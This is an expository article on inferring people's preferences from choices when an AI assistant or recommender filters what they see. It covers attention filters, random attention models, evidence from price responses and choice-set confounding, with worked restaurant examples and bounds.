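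| Monotone interpretation | The AI agent | y, on the longer list | x is better than y |

In the last row, "better" means ranked higher by the agent. An operator that logged the agent's bookings as the diner's choices would learn the agent's preferences. Several rankings may fit those bookings, and Kops and Tsakas warn that an agent's recommendations could all match the user's preferences even though the underlying rankings differ.

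The agent can make these two choices only if it sometimes picks something that isn't on the menu. If it picks x when x is the only option, then x is in I({x}) and, by monotonicity, also in I({x, y}). But it picks y from {x, y}, so it ranks y above x, which contradicts the conclusion in the table. So it must pick something else when the menu contains only x. Kops and Tsakas prove more generally that a monotone agent that always picks from the menu satisfies the weak axiom. An operator that saw this pattern could offer the agent only the ramen bar and check what it books. If it books the ramen bar, its interpretation isn't monotone, and the conclusion that it ranks x above y no longer follows.

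An analyst can recover the agent's whole ranking if the agent is monotone and also never interprets one menu as part of another unless it really is. Kops and Tsakas show that the only mistakes left are then consistent mix-ups, as if someone had swapped the restaurants' names. The agent's picks from one-option menus reveal the swaps, and its other choices then reveal its ranking. The agent is predictable but not necessarily useful, since in one of their examples it picks the wrong option from every one-option menu.

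### Which AI filters qualify

An operator that logs the shown menus can apply these arguments to them directly and needs an assumption only about the diner's own attention. An outside analyst may know only which restaurants were available and where the diner ate. That analyst has to treat the assistant's filter as part of the diner's attention, so it matters whether the software behaves like an attention filter. Suppose first that the diner considers everything on the screen.

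A list of the top N options by a fixed score behaves like an attention filter. If an assistant shows its five highest-scoring restaurants, the list stays the same when the restaurant in fortieth place closes. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the three cheapest suppliers and the first page of search results as similar cases. A top-N list is also a competition filter, because a restaurant can't fall in the ranking when others disappear. An analyst who knows that the assistant uses such a list can therefore infer the full ranking y, x, z from the two choices above. If the list had two places and the bistro scored lowest, the diner would have seen the ramen bar and the pizzeria at first, then the ramen bar and the bistro once the pizzeria was gone.

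The score has to be fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on which other options are available. Some filters rescale scores before applying a cutoff, which can violate this condition. Suppose restaurants A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0. The filter rescales the scores so that the best available option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then shows everything within 0.2 of the best. A gets 1, B gets 0.9 and C gets 0, so the diner sees A and B. If C closes, B becomes the worst option and its rescaled score drops to 0, so she sees only A.

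Suppose she prefers C to B and B to A. She picks B while C is open, and A after C closes. An analyst who assumes an attention filter will conclude that she considered C and prefers B to C. In fact, C is her favourite and was never on her screen. An analyst who assumes a competition filter will conclude that she prefers A to B, although she chose B over A when she could see both. Measuring the cutoff in points below the best score, without rescaling, would prevent both errors.

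A filter can also have one property without the other, as when it picks a category first. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a buyer who goes to the bike shop with the largest range and considers only the bikes there. An assistant might similarly list only the matches in the neighbourhood that has the most. Suppose the ramen bar and the pizzeria are by the harbour, the bistro is in the old town, and the assistant chooses the old town in a tie. The diner sees the ramen bar and the pizzeria and picks the ramen bar. When the pizzeria closes, the neighbourhoods tie, so the assistant shows only the bistro and she goes there. Treating the assistant as an attention filter leads to the sound conclusion that she prefers ramen to pizza. Treating it as a competition filter leads to the conclusion that she prefers the bistro to ramen, which is unjustified because she never saw them together.

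| What the assistant shows | Attention filter? | Competition filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that meets a fixed requirement, such as being vegan | Yes | Yes |
| The top N by a fixed score | Yes | Yes |
| Everything within a set number of points of the best score | Yes | Yes |
| All matches in the neighbourhood with the most matches | Yes | No |
| The top N by a fixed score, minus any that fail a requirement | No | Yes |
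| Everything within 0.2 of the best, after rescaling from worst to best | No | No |

The fifth row depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a vegan café scores 3, a steakhouse 2 and a vegan curry house 1. The assistant takes the top two, then drops the steakhouse because it believes the diner is vegan, so she sees only the café and picks it. When the steakhouse closes, the curry house moves into the top two, and she picks that instead. From this change, an analyst who assumed an attention filter would conclude that she had considered the steakhouse and preferred the café. If the assistant is wrong about her diet, the steakhouse could be her favourite. Had it applied the vegan requirement first and then taken the top two, it would have shown her the café and the curry house both times. The order can affect the result when one step is a top-N list. Emenuga, who models filters applied in sequence,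 shows that it makes no difference when every step is a fixed requirement.

The diner's own attention can act as the second step. Suppose the assistant has no vegan requirement and shows her the café and the steakhouse, but she skips the steakhouse because its photo hasn't loaded. If the steakhouse closes, the curry house takes its place on the list, and if she then switches to the curry house, the outside analyst makes the same mistake as before. The top-N list and her habit of skipping restaurants without photos are each attention filters, but their combination is not. An operator with a log can avoid this error, because the log records that the closure also put the curry house on her screen.

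All of these results assume that the filter stays the same between the two choices. Suppose an assistant shows every restaurant that scores at least 7, and the ramen bar and the bistro pass while the pizzeria doesn't. The diner picks the ramen bar. The pizzeria then closes, and an unrelated update lowers the ramen bar's score to 6, so she sees only the bistro and picks it. An analyst who compared the two choices would attribute the change to the pizzeria's closure and conclude that she prefers ramen to pizza, which may be false. The operator can guard against this by storing the filter's version with each choice and comparing only choices made under the same version. If the filter updates after every choice, no two choices share a version, and the operator can't make the comparison unless it also logged the menus shown.

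The operator can also test the software directly, which it can't do with a person's attention. It can take a real request, remove one restaurant the assistant didn't show, and see whether the list changes. With six hundred restaurants and a list of five, testing each of the others takes 595 runs, and the results apply only to that menu. If the assistant's list varies from run to run, the operator also has to repeat each test enough times to tell the effect of removing the restaurant from chance.

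### When the choices look consistent

Even when the attention-filter assumption is correct, choices reveal preferences only if removing an unchosen option changes what the person picks. Suppose a diner's choices satisfy the weak axiom, so removing a restaurant she didn't pick never changes her pick. Her choices are then consistent with her considering only the restaurant she picks from each menu, which is a valid attention filter. Every ranking of the restaurants fits those choices, so an analyst learns nothing about her preferences and would learn more from someone whose choices look erratic.

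Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used an experiment by Inoue and Shirai in which 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose between ways of receiving 2,400 yen in instalments. Each student chose from 20 menus, each with two to eight of the ten payment plans. A complete ranking of the ten plans contains 45 pairwise comparisons.

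All the students' choices fitted the attention-filter model, but for 63% of the students the model revealed no preferences. About half of these students chose consistently. The other half chose inconsistently, but not in a way that revealed a preference under the model. Preferences were presumably hard to identify partly because 20 menus are a small sample of the 1,013 that ten plans allow, so few of them differ by exactly one plan.

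Freer and Nosratabadi's remedy is an attention floor, a minimum number of options that a person considers on every menu. If a menu has fewer options than the floor, she considers all of them. A floor of two means that she compares the option she picks with at least one other.

They illustrate this with a person who picks x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. These choices are consistent, so they reveal nothing about her preferences under the general model. With a floor of two, she considered both options in each pair, so she prefers x to z and y to w. She also compared x with at least one other option in the menu of three, so she prefers x to y or x to w. If she prefers x to y, she also prefers x to w, because she prefers y to w. She therefore prefers x to w in either case. Freer and Nosratabadi wrote an algorithm that finds every such conclusion in a set of choices, including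 those that follow only from combining "or" statements such as "she prefers x to y or x to w".

The table gives their results for several floors. To see how demanding each version was, they also tested it on simulated people who were equally likely to pick any option on a menu.

| Minimum number of options considered | Students whose choices fit | Random choosers who fit | Average share of the 45 comparisons recovered |
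|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the general model) | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| 8 (always the whole menu) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

Assuming that students consider at least two options from each menu, rather than at least one, barely worsens the fit and recovers about nine comparisons per student, roughly a third of what assuming full attention would give. For the average student, it also identifies a plan that the student prefers to at least four of the other nine. The results hold when Freer and Nosratabadi leave out two-option menus, where considering at least two options means considering them all.

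The 99% is weaker support for the floor than it appears. The students' choices are compatible with at least one comparison per menu, but they could have passed without making any, and nearly half of the random choosers also pass. The test is more serious with a floor of three or four, but fewer of the students pass it.

The assumption may also be less safe for an assistant's suggestions than for a laboratory task. The diner who always takes the first restaurant on a list with a fixed order chooses consistently, and under the general model nothing can be inferred about her preferences, which is correct. A learner that assumed she always considers at least two options would treat each of her choices from a pair as a preference and take the assistant's ranking to be hers.

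Masatlioglu and colleagues had already observed that if a person always considers at least two options, an analyst who sees her choose from every pair can learn her complete ranking. Freer and Nosratabadi object that this takes 45 choices for ten options. For 600 restaurants, it would take 179,700.

Evidence about what the diner considered can replace some of these assumptions. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest getting it from eye tracking and online shops' tracking systems. If she opens the pizzeria's page and reads its menu before booking the ramen bar, the learner can infer that she prefers ramen to pizza without waiting for her choice to change. If she later picks the pizzeria from a list that includes the ramen bar, and her tastes haven't changed, the learner can also infer that she overlooked the ramen bar that time. A missing click is harder to interpret, because she can rule out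 a restaurant after reading only its name.

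## Estimating how likely each option was to be considered

An attention filter fixes what a person considers on each menu, so she should make the same pick every time she sees that menu. In practice, she may skim past the ramen bar on Monday and notice it on Friday. Economists have therefore built models that give each option some chance of being considered, and they try to estimate that chance from choices.

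### Noticing each option independently

*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models a person with a fixed ranking of the options. She notices each available option independently, with a probability specific to that option, and picks the best one she notices, or nothing if she notices none.

Suppose she prefers restaurant A to restaurant B, and notices A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8. She picks A whenever she notices it, which is 50% of the time. She picks B when she misses A and notices B, which is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the time. In the remaining 10% she misses both.

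| Menu | Picks A | Picks B | Picks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B only | not available | 80% | 20% |
| A only | 50% | not available | 50% |

Removing A doubles B's share, but removing B leaves A's share unchanged. In this model, removing an option can raise another's share only if the removed option ranks higher, so A must rank above B. She picks B only when she has missed A, and A's presence halves B's share, so she notices A with probability 0.5. In general, if removing A multiplies B's share by r, she notices A with probability 1 − 1/r.

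Manzini and Mariotti prove that no other model produces effects of removal that are both asymmetric and independent of the menu. They also prove that the choices uniquely determine the ranking and the noticing probabilities. Both removals are needed, because an analyst who had only seen A removed couldn't tell inattention from ordinary logit tastes. A logit model with weights of 5 for A, 4 for B and 1 for picking nothing gives exactly the same first two rows as the table and differs only in the third, where it predicts that 83% would pick A when B is gone.

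The learner also needs data on how often people picked nothing. If the operator kept only completed bookings, the first row would show 56% for A and 44% for B, and each of the other rows would show 100%. Removing either restaurant would then raise the other's share, erasing the asymmetry that revealed the ranking. This is a serious gap in many logs, since users of the Norwegian marketplace FINN.no clicked nothing in about three quarters of recorded interactions. Even with a complete record, the estimated noticing probabilities can be too low, because the model attributes every visit without a booking to inattention. A diner who reads both restaurants' menus, likes neither and stays at home counts as someone who noticed neither.

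### Dropping independence

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, give up independence and keep a single condition. Write μ(T | S) for the probability that a person facing menu S considers exactly the options in T. If x is on the menu but not in T, then

μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S − x).

The idea is that possible consideration sets compete for her attention. Removing x eliminates every set that contained x, so T has fewer competitors and can't become less likely. An attention filter is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The condition also holds when she notices each option independently.

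Under this condition, if A's share falls when B is removed, the person prefers A to B. Removing B can't reduce how often she picks A from consideration sets without B, because each of those sets is at least as likely as before and A is still the best option in it. The fall must therefore come from occasions when she considered B and picked A over it.

Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with a shopper who likes product C best, then A, then B. She makes 85% of her searches on an engine that always lists B first, then A, then C. It shows three results on her laptop (20% of all her searches), two on her tablet (50%) and one on her phone (15%). For the remaining 15% of her searches, she uses a second engine and opens only the top link. That link leads to a page about A that also describes C, or to B when A is unavailable.

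| Available products | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| A and B | 85% | 15% | not available |
| A and C | 15% | not available | 85% |
| B and C | not available | 30% | 70% |

When B is unavailable, C moves up onto the shopper's tablet screen and A's share falls from 50% to 15%. An analyst can correctly conclude that she prefers A to B. No other removal lowers any option's share, so the analyst learns nothing about where C ranks. Brady and Rehbeck's logit attention model is more specific. It gives every possible consideration set a weight and makes the set's probability proportional to that weight. This model fits the shopper's choices, but it wrongly ranks the options A, B, C, when C is her favourite.

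In Manzini and Mariotti's model, however, removing one option never lowers another's share. An analyst who assumed only the weaker monotonicity condition would therefore learn nothing about the preferences of the diner who noticed A half the time, whereas assuming independence would reveal her whole ranking.

The condition is weak, but choices among as few as three restaurants can contradict it. Suppose that when only two are listed, a diner always picks ramen over pizza, pizza over the bistro and the bistro over ramen, but when all three are listed she picks each at least occasionally. Taking the pizzeria off the full list reduces ramen's share to zero, which under the model means she prefers ramen to pizza. By the same argument she prefers pizza to the bistro and the bistro to ramen, and no ranking allows all three preferences. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that only a cycle of this kind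 can contradict the model.

Shares in real data also move by chance, so checking a proposed ranking requires a statistical test. If B ranks above A, removing B should never lower A's share on any menu. The analyst lists all such inequalities for the ranking, divides each observed violation by its standard error and takes the largest result. The analyst then simulates how large that result would get by chance if the ranking were compatible with the true shares. Suppose there are 400 choices from {A, B, C} and 400 from {A, C}, and A's share falls from 50% to 40% when B is removed. That violation is about 2.9 standard errors, enough to reject all three rankings that put B above A at the usual 5% level. The rankings that the test doesn't reject form a confidence set. With ten options and data on every menu, each ranking implies 11,520 inequalities.

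The model assumes a single ranking, which may belong to one person observed many times or to a group with the same tastes. If an operator pools users with different tastes, a fall in A's share shows only that some of them prefer A to B.

### Learning from prices

Shops seldom withdraw products one at a time, but they often change prices. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) show in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* how to use people's responses to those changes to separate inattention from dislike.

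If people consider every option and a dollar matters equally to them whichever option they spend it on, adding a dollar to A's price moves as many people to B as adding a dollar to B's price moves to A. In a logit model, both numbers equal the sensitivity to price times A's share times B's share. Limited attention can break this symmetry, because a price may affect whether people look at an option as well as whether they like it.

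Suppose people keep their current insurance plan unless something prompts them to compare. At the moment 20% compare, and half of those choose a rival plan, so the rival has 10% of the market. If the rival's premium rises by $10, it loses one percentage point to the current plan. If the current plan's premium rises by $10 instead, the rival gains three points, because the increase also prompts more people to compare. The two extra points are a fifth of the rival's share, so the number of people comparing must have risen by about a fifth. For small changes,

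proportional change in attention = (rival's gain when the current plan's price rises − current plan's gain when the rival's price rises) / rival's share.

This gives the change in attention but not its level. An analyst who saw only the market shares would know that comparing had become a fifth more common, but not that it started at 20%. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would compare if the current plan became expensive enough, and add up the proportional changes between the observed price and that extreme. If the analyst assumes a logit formula for attention, two different prices for the current plan are enough. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl derive similar results for a model in which people notice each option independently, with a probability that depends on its own price and features, and for a hybrid of the two models.

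Under these assumptions, unequal responses are evidence of limited attention. Equal responses aren't evidence of full attention, because responses to prices stay symmetric whenever the chance of noticing a product doesn't depend on its price or features, no matter how many products people miss.

#### The bookstore experiment

To check the method, the researchers needed choices from menus they knew. They had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each among ten products from the university bookstore. Each time, a student saw a random subset of the products at random prices and had to spend at least ten seconds on the screen. Each student received the product from one of their 50 choices, plus whatever remained of a $25 allowance. Half the products appeared less often than the others, and any product was more likely to appear when its price was high.

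The researchers then estimated the students' tastes in three ways. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A more negative price coefficient means students disliked high prices more.

| What the learner assumed | Effect of price | Product 1 compared with product 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw all ten products | −0.054 (0.003) | −1.41 (0.05) |
| Menus unknown, attention estimated | −0.196 (0.028) | 1.47 (0.54) |
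| Menus known | −0.173 (0.004) | 0.37 (0.07) |

The full-menu learner estimated the price effect at less than a third of its true size, because it accounted for the frequent purchases of expensive products by treating students as less sensitive to price than they were. It also ranked product 1, one of the rarer products, far below product 10, although students slightly preferred product 1. The attention model's estimate of the price effect was close to the true value, even though the model was given no menus. It also estimated the effect of price on whether a product appeared at 0.137, compared with a true value of 0.15.

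The experiment was a favourable test because the researchers generated the menus with the same independent-noticing model that they later estimated. The results therefore show that the method works on real tastes when its model of attention is correct, but not that attention outside the laboratory follows that model.

#### Health plans

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the hybrid model to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people. Their data cover 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, each with about 12 plans to choose from. In 93.7% of cases, people stayed with the plan they already had. They might have stayed because changing plans is a nuisance or because they never looked at the alternatives, and these explanations imply very different things about what they want.

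Decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the current plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums, which suggests inattention. A logit model that assumed full attention could fit the inertia only with a $1,224 cost of getting used to a new plan, compared with $287 in the hybrid model. The hybrid model estimated that only 15% of people considered any plan besides their own in a given year, and that those who did considered about seven.

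The difference matters for a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan while letting them opt out. If people paid full attention, they would all switch back and the policy would change nothing. In simulations with the hybrid model, 96% of those moved would stay, but the average gain across everyone would be only $46 a year. Moving only the 24% whose savings exceeded the cost of adjusting would raise that average to $114, or $479 for each person moved. Nobody had tried the policy, and the simulations hold premiums fixed, although insurers would probably change them. The estimates still show why an assistant that automatically renews a user's usual choice shouldn't take a lack of objection as strong evidence that the user likes it.

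### Assuming only a minimum

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, ask what an analyst can learn without a theory of how people come to consider particular options. They assume only that everyone considers at least a known minimum number of options. This resembles the attention floor that Freer and Nosratabadi used for individual students, but the aim here is to learn how tastes vary across a population. In both approaches, choices reveal nothing about preferences if the minimum is one option.

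If there are five options and a person considers at least three, she can miss at most two, so her pick is one of her three favourites. In general, with n options and a minimum of k considered, her pick is one of her top n − k + 1. If 65% of people choose one of the five options, at least 65% must have it among their top three. The same applies to any group of options, and an analyst can rule out every distribution of tastes that violates one of these limits.

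Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to 111,890 households that bought collision cover from a US car insurer. Each household could choose one of five deductibles (the amount it pays itself after an accident), ranging from $100 to $1,000. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much households dislike risk. The table expresses average risk aversion as the amount a household would pay, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

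| Assumption about the deductibles considered | 95% interval for the extra payment |
|---|---|
| At least three, chosen in any way | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with each deductible noticed independently | $211 to $216 |

Both narrow intervals lie inside the wide one, but they don't overlap. An analyst who had tried only independent noticing would have reported an answer precise to within a few dollars, with most of that precision coming from the assumption about attention. The wide interval also depends on an assumption, because it uses a particular formula for attitudes to risk. By further assuming that the number of deductibles a household considers doesn't depend on its attitude to risk, Barseghyan and colleagues found that more than three quarters of households must have considered fewer than five.

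Their approach lets the options a person considers depend in any way on that person's tastes. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's main results, by contrast, require the unobserved influences on attention to be unrelated to the unobserved influences on taste. An assistant that tailors its lists to each user is likely to violate this requirement.

By the same arithmetic, an outside analyst can learn little from a heavily filtered menu without further assumptions. If an assistant shows a diner five of a city's six hundred restaurants and she considers all five, the analyst can conclude only that her pick is among her top 596, because she preferred it to the other four.

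### What a fixed-length list does to these models

An outside analyst who has no log of which restaurants the assistant showed must treat the assistant's filter as part of the diner's attention. A model that assumes each restaurant is noticed independently then describes this attention poorly, because including one restaurant on a list of fixed length keeps another out.

Suppose an assistant shows a diner two of three restaurants, A, B and C, with each pair appearing equally often. She considers both restaurants shown and ranks A first, then B, then C, so she picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. If A closes, the assistant always shows B and C, and B's share triples. If B closes, the assistant always shows A and C, and A's share rises by half. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the first change would mean that A ranks above B, and the second that B ranks above A. An analyst who saw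 both changes would know that the model was wrong, but one who saw only B close would conclude that the diner prefers B to A, even though A's share rose only because the assistant showed it more often.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that their independence assumption fails when people consider a fixed number of top-ranked options. Their price comparison can also miss a filter. For example, an assistant might recommend only the restaurant with the highest score, where the score falls with price and includes some random variation. If diners book whatever it recommends, their bookings look exactly like those of people who considered every restaurant and whose tastes matched the assistant's scores. Responses to prices are symmetric, so the analyst finds no sign of inattention and mistakes the assistant's sensitivity to price for the diners' own.

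The monotonicity condition fits this setting better. If the assistant scores each restaurant separately, every list it produces is a top-N list and therefore an attention filter, even if the scores vary at random between requests. Cattaneo and colleagues show that a random mixture of attention filters satisfies their condition, provided the mixture doesn't depend on what is available. In the example with three restaurants, B's share falls from a third to zero when C closes, because the assistant then always shows A beside B. An analyst who relied on this condition would correctly conclude that the diner prefers B to C. Closing either A or B doesn't lower the other's share, so the analyst would draw no conclusion about which of those two she prefers.

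### What remains when there is a log

An operator that logs the menus its assistant shows doesn't need to estimate how likely the assistant was to list each option. If the assistant lists a restaurant for 10% of requests and diners notice it on half of those lists, an outsider can at best estimate that it had a 5% chance of being considered. The operator can count the 10% and only has to estimate how often diners notice the restaurant when it is listed. The operator can also take each list as given, so it no longer matters that one restaurant took another's place on it.

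The bookstore experiment suggests how much such a log can improve precision. Knowing the menus reduced the standard error of the price effect from 0.028 to 0.004. Without the menus, the researchers would have needed roughly fifty times as many choices for the same precision. However, the students' screens were simple, and the researchers treated every product on them as considered. The operator still has to allow for diners who don't read all of an assistant's list.

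Menu position complicates that task. Suppose diners notice the first option with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The assistant puts A first and B second, but diners prefer B. They pick B 40% of the time, and A 0.8 × 0.6, or 48% of the time. If the assistant drops A, B moves up to first place and its share doubles to 80%. A learner that ignored position would wrongly infer from this change that diners prefer A to B and notice A only half the time.

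To avoid this mistake, the learner can let the probability of noticing a restaurant depend on its place in the list. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating search rank and eye-tracking data this way, as correlates of attention rather than direct measurements of it. The operator can also compare only lists on which B held the same place. The monotonicity condition doesn't need this correction if diners notice each place independently and never notice a lower place more often than a higher one. In this example, neither restaurant's share falls when the other is removed, so a learner using the condition would draw no conclusion rather than a wrong one.

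That protection can disappear if the assistant presents a restaurant differently depending on what else is on the list. Cattaneo and colleagues note that their condition may fail when the chance of noticing an option depends on the rest of the menu. Suppose an assistant lists a pizzeria and two ramen bars, North and South, and adds a photo only to the one that stands out. Diners notice only the pizzeria, and all of them pick it. When South closes, neither remaining restaurant stands out, so the assistant adds photos to both. Diners now notice North, which they prefer, and the pizzeria's share falls from 100% to zero. The condition would imply that diners prefer the pizzeria to South, but they never noticed South, which may be everyone's favourite. An operator can guard against this by logging photos and descriptions along with names, and by comparing two lists only if the restaurants they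 share were presented the same way in both.

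## When the filter picks menus to suit the person

Choice set confounding can mislead an operator even if it logs every menu in full and its users consider every option shown. When choices differ between two menus, the difference may come from the options on the menus, or the people who saw one menu may already have wanted different things from the people who saw the other.

Wang illustrates this with a delivery app in a city with two restaurants, a sushi place called Aki (a) and a pizzeria called Bella Napoli (b). Half the users like Aki best and half like Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, a high-end sushi place called Chiyo (c), then joins the app, and everyone ranks it last. The app has no data yet on who likes Chiyo, so it adds Chiyo to the menus of users who seem, from their past orders, to like sushi. It sometimes misjudges users and sometimes experiments, so sushi lovers see all three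 restaurants 90% of the time and pizza lovers 10% of the time. Otherwise users see only Aki and Bella Napoli. With 1,000 users, the app's log looks like this, except that it doesn't record who loves sushi and who loves pizza.

| | Saw {a, b} | Saw {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi lovers, who pick a | 50 | 450 |
| Pizza lovers, who pick b | 450 | 50 |
| Share who pick a | 10% | 90% |

Nobody picks Chiyo, and its presence doesn't affect anyone's choice, yet Aki's share is nine times as high on menus that include Chiyo. An analyst who ignored how the app assigns menus would probably conclude that Chiyo was acting as a decoy and producing an attraction effect, and might recommend listing an overpriced sushi bar next to Aki.

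The models of attention in the previous section can lead to wrong conclusions here too. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, removing an option raises another's share only if the removed option ranks higher. Bella Napoli's share rises from 10% to 90% when Chiyo is missing, so an analyst using the model would conclude that users rank Chiyo above Bella Napoli, though none of them do. Aki's share falls in the same comparison, which is inconsistent with the model, so an analyst who checked both restaurants would at least know that something was wrong.

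Delivery apps work roughly like this. The Latin American platform iFood recommends newly created collections of food by comparing their contents with what each user likes (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025, *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*). Uber Eats ranks restaurants for each user with a model that takes the user's past clicks and orders as input (Chen, Chen and Patel, 2026, *Next-Gen Restaurant Recommendation with Generative Modeling and Real-Time Features*).

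*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this sorting matters at Netflix, where five of the six authors worked. It compares the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap arises because the users who get the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. The recommendation causes the rest. The effect it would have on an average user makes up 7% of the gap, and the extra effect it has on the users who get it makes up 42%.

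These figures come from a model that assumes recommendations vary only by chance among users who look the same to Netflix's system. In a separate randomised experiment, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. Netflix is a milder case than the delivery app, however, because its users can search for any title in the catalogue.

### What everyone would choose from the same menu

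P(a | M) is the share of people shown menu M who pick a. The counterfactual choice probability, P*(a | M), is more useful for learning preferences. It is the share of the whole population that would pick a if everyone saw M. In the delivery example, P(a | {a, b}) is 10% and P(a | {a, b, c}) is 90%, but P* is 50% for both menus.

P would equal P* if the app assigned menus at random, and Wang calls any difference between them selection bias. In a random utility model, P* depends only on how people rank the options, so if their tastes stay the same, any update to the filter can change P but not P*.

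Wang asks what an analyst can learn about P* from a log that records how often each menu appeared and how often people picked each option from it. Multiplying these frequencies gives d(M, a), the share of all users who saw M and picked a. In the example, d({a, b}, a) is 0.05, because half the users saw that menu and a tenth of those users picked Aki.

### Any log fits a population of consistent people

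Wang's first theorem is discouraging. For any collection of menus, with any frequencies and any choice shares on each menu, there is a population of people with fixed rankings, and a way of assigning menus to them, that would produce exactly those data.

The proof constructs such a population. For each menu M and each option a on it, the proof creates a group that makes up a share d(M, a) of the population. Everyone in the group ranks a first and the other options in any order, and the filter shows them M, so they all pick a. The groups who see M add up to the share of users who saw M in the log, and the proportion of their members who pick a matches the log. This holds for every menu, so the population reproduces all the data.

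The theorem can explain even the earlier cycle of ramen over pizza, pizza over the bistro and the bistro over ramen, if different people made each choice. For example, everyone is consistent if the assistant shows the first pair only to people who like ramen best, the second only to people who like pizza best, and the third only to people who like the bistro best.

Economists usually test whether people choose consistently by comparing menus. One test, regularity, requires that adding an option never raises another option's share. It follows from the random utility model because anyone who picks Aki from three restaurants would still pick it if one of the others were removed. The delivery data violate regularity badly, even though every user chooses consistently. If menus can depend on tastes, a violation can mean either that people choose inconsistently or that different people saw the two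 menus, and the analyst can't tell which from these data. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, had already proved that a mixture of people who each follow a logit model can produce any choice shares when menus depend on tastes.

The theorem concerns data in which the analyst doesn't know which choices came from the same person. An operator that links each user's choices over time can still detect when someone picks Aki over Bella Napoli on Monday and does the opposite on Friday, as long as it assumes the user's tastes haven't changed.

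Linked choices can sometimes replace a missing log of menus. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) gives conditions under which an analyst can recover menus and tastes from repeated choices, even when menus and tastes are related. Either the record of repeated choices must be long enough, or people must face a limited variety of menus. An assistant that compiles a new shortlist for each request would probably fail the second condition.

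### Bounds on what everyone would choose

The log still provides some information about preferences despite the theorem. Someone who picks Aki when Bella Napoli is also on the menu prefers Aki to Bella Napoli, whatever the filter's reason for showing that menu. An analyst can use each choice to work out whether the person would, wouldn't or might pick a given option from another menu, and then count the cases in each group.

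To bound P*(a | M), the analyst sorts users into three groups:

- Users who picked a from a menu that included everything on M would certainly pick a from M.
- Users who picked some other option on M when a was also available would certainly not pick a from M, because they prefer the other option.
- The remaining users might or might not pick a from M.

The first group gives the lower bound and the second gives the upper bound:

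lower bound = sum of d(B, a) over all menus B that include everything on M

upper bound = 1 − sum of d(B, b) over all menus B that include a, and all options b other than a that are on both B and M

The range can't be narrowed without further assumptions, because each person in the third group might or might not pick a from M. Someone who picked a from a menu without x, another option on M, might rank a first, or might rank x first and a second. Someone who picked b from a menu without a might rank a first and b second, or might prefer another option on M to a. Someone who picked an option that isn't on M might have a as their second choice, or something else on M. The log is therefore consistent with everyone in the third group picking a from M, and also with none of them doing so.

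Wang derives the same formulas in a different way, by treating the problem as one of transporting goods. Each ranking supplies some share of the population, and each combination of menu and choice demands some share. A ranking can supply a combination only if people with that ranking would make that choice from that menu. A 1957 theorem by David Gale determines which supplies can meet the demands, and a 1971 result by Lloyd Shapley reduces the answer to the two sums. Without that reduction, an analyst with ten restaurants would have to handle more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

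The delivery example needs only five numbers: d({a, b}, a) = 0.05, d({a, b}, b) = 0.45, d({a, b, c}, a) = 0.45, d({a, b, c}, b) = 0.05 and d({a, b, c}, c) = 0.

| Choice if everyone saw the menu | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a from {a, b} | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 | 1 − (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.5 |
| a from {a, b, c} | 0.45 | 1 − (0.45 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.5 |
| b from {a, b, c} | 0.05 | 1 − (0.05 + 0.45 + 0) = 0.5 |
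| c from {a, b, c} | 0 | 1 − (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.5 |

Exactly half the population would choose Aki over Bella Napoli. The upper and lower bounds are equal because every user saw both restaurants and picked one of them. If everyone saw all three restaurants, between 45% and 50% would choose Aki, because the 50 people who picked it without seeing Chiyo might have preferred Chiyo. Nobody who saw Chiyo chose it, but up to half the population might, because the other 500 users never saw it.

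Wang observes that, by these bounds, adding Chiyo can't raise Aki's share, so the apparent decoy effect disappears. This shows that the data can be explained without a decoy effect, but it isn't evidence against one, because the random utility model already assumes that adding an option never makes anyone switch to a different existing option. If Chiyo did make Aki look like a bargain, the log could have been the same, and the analyst would then have calculated the same bounds.

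The bounds also depend on how many people saw each menu. Suppose Aki still gets 10% of the choices from {a, b} and 90% of the choices from {a, b, c}, but only 1% of users see the longer menu. Then between 0.9% and 10.8% of the population would choose Aki from all three restaurants. Wang complains that researchers often keep the percentages for each menu and throw away the totals. An analyst who did that couldn't distinguish this case from the original one.

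The formulas also give bounds for menus the app has never shown. Nobody in the example chose between Aki and Chiyo alone, but the 450 people who picked Aki from all three restaurants would also pick it from that pair, so at least 45% of the population would choose Aki over Chiyo. The upper bound is 100%, which is the true share.

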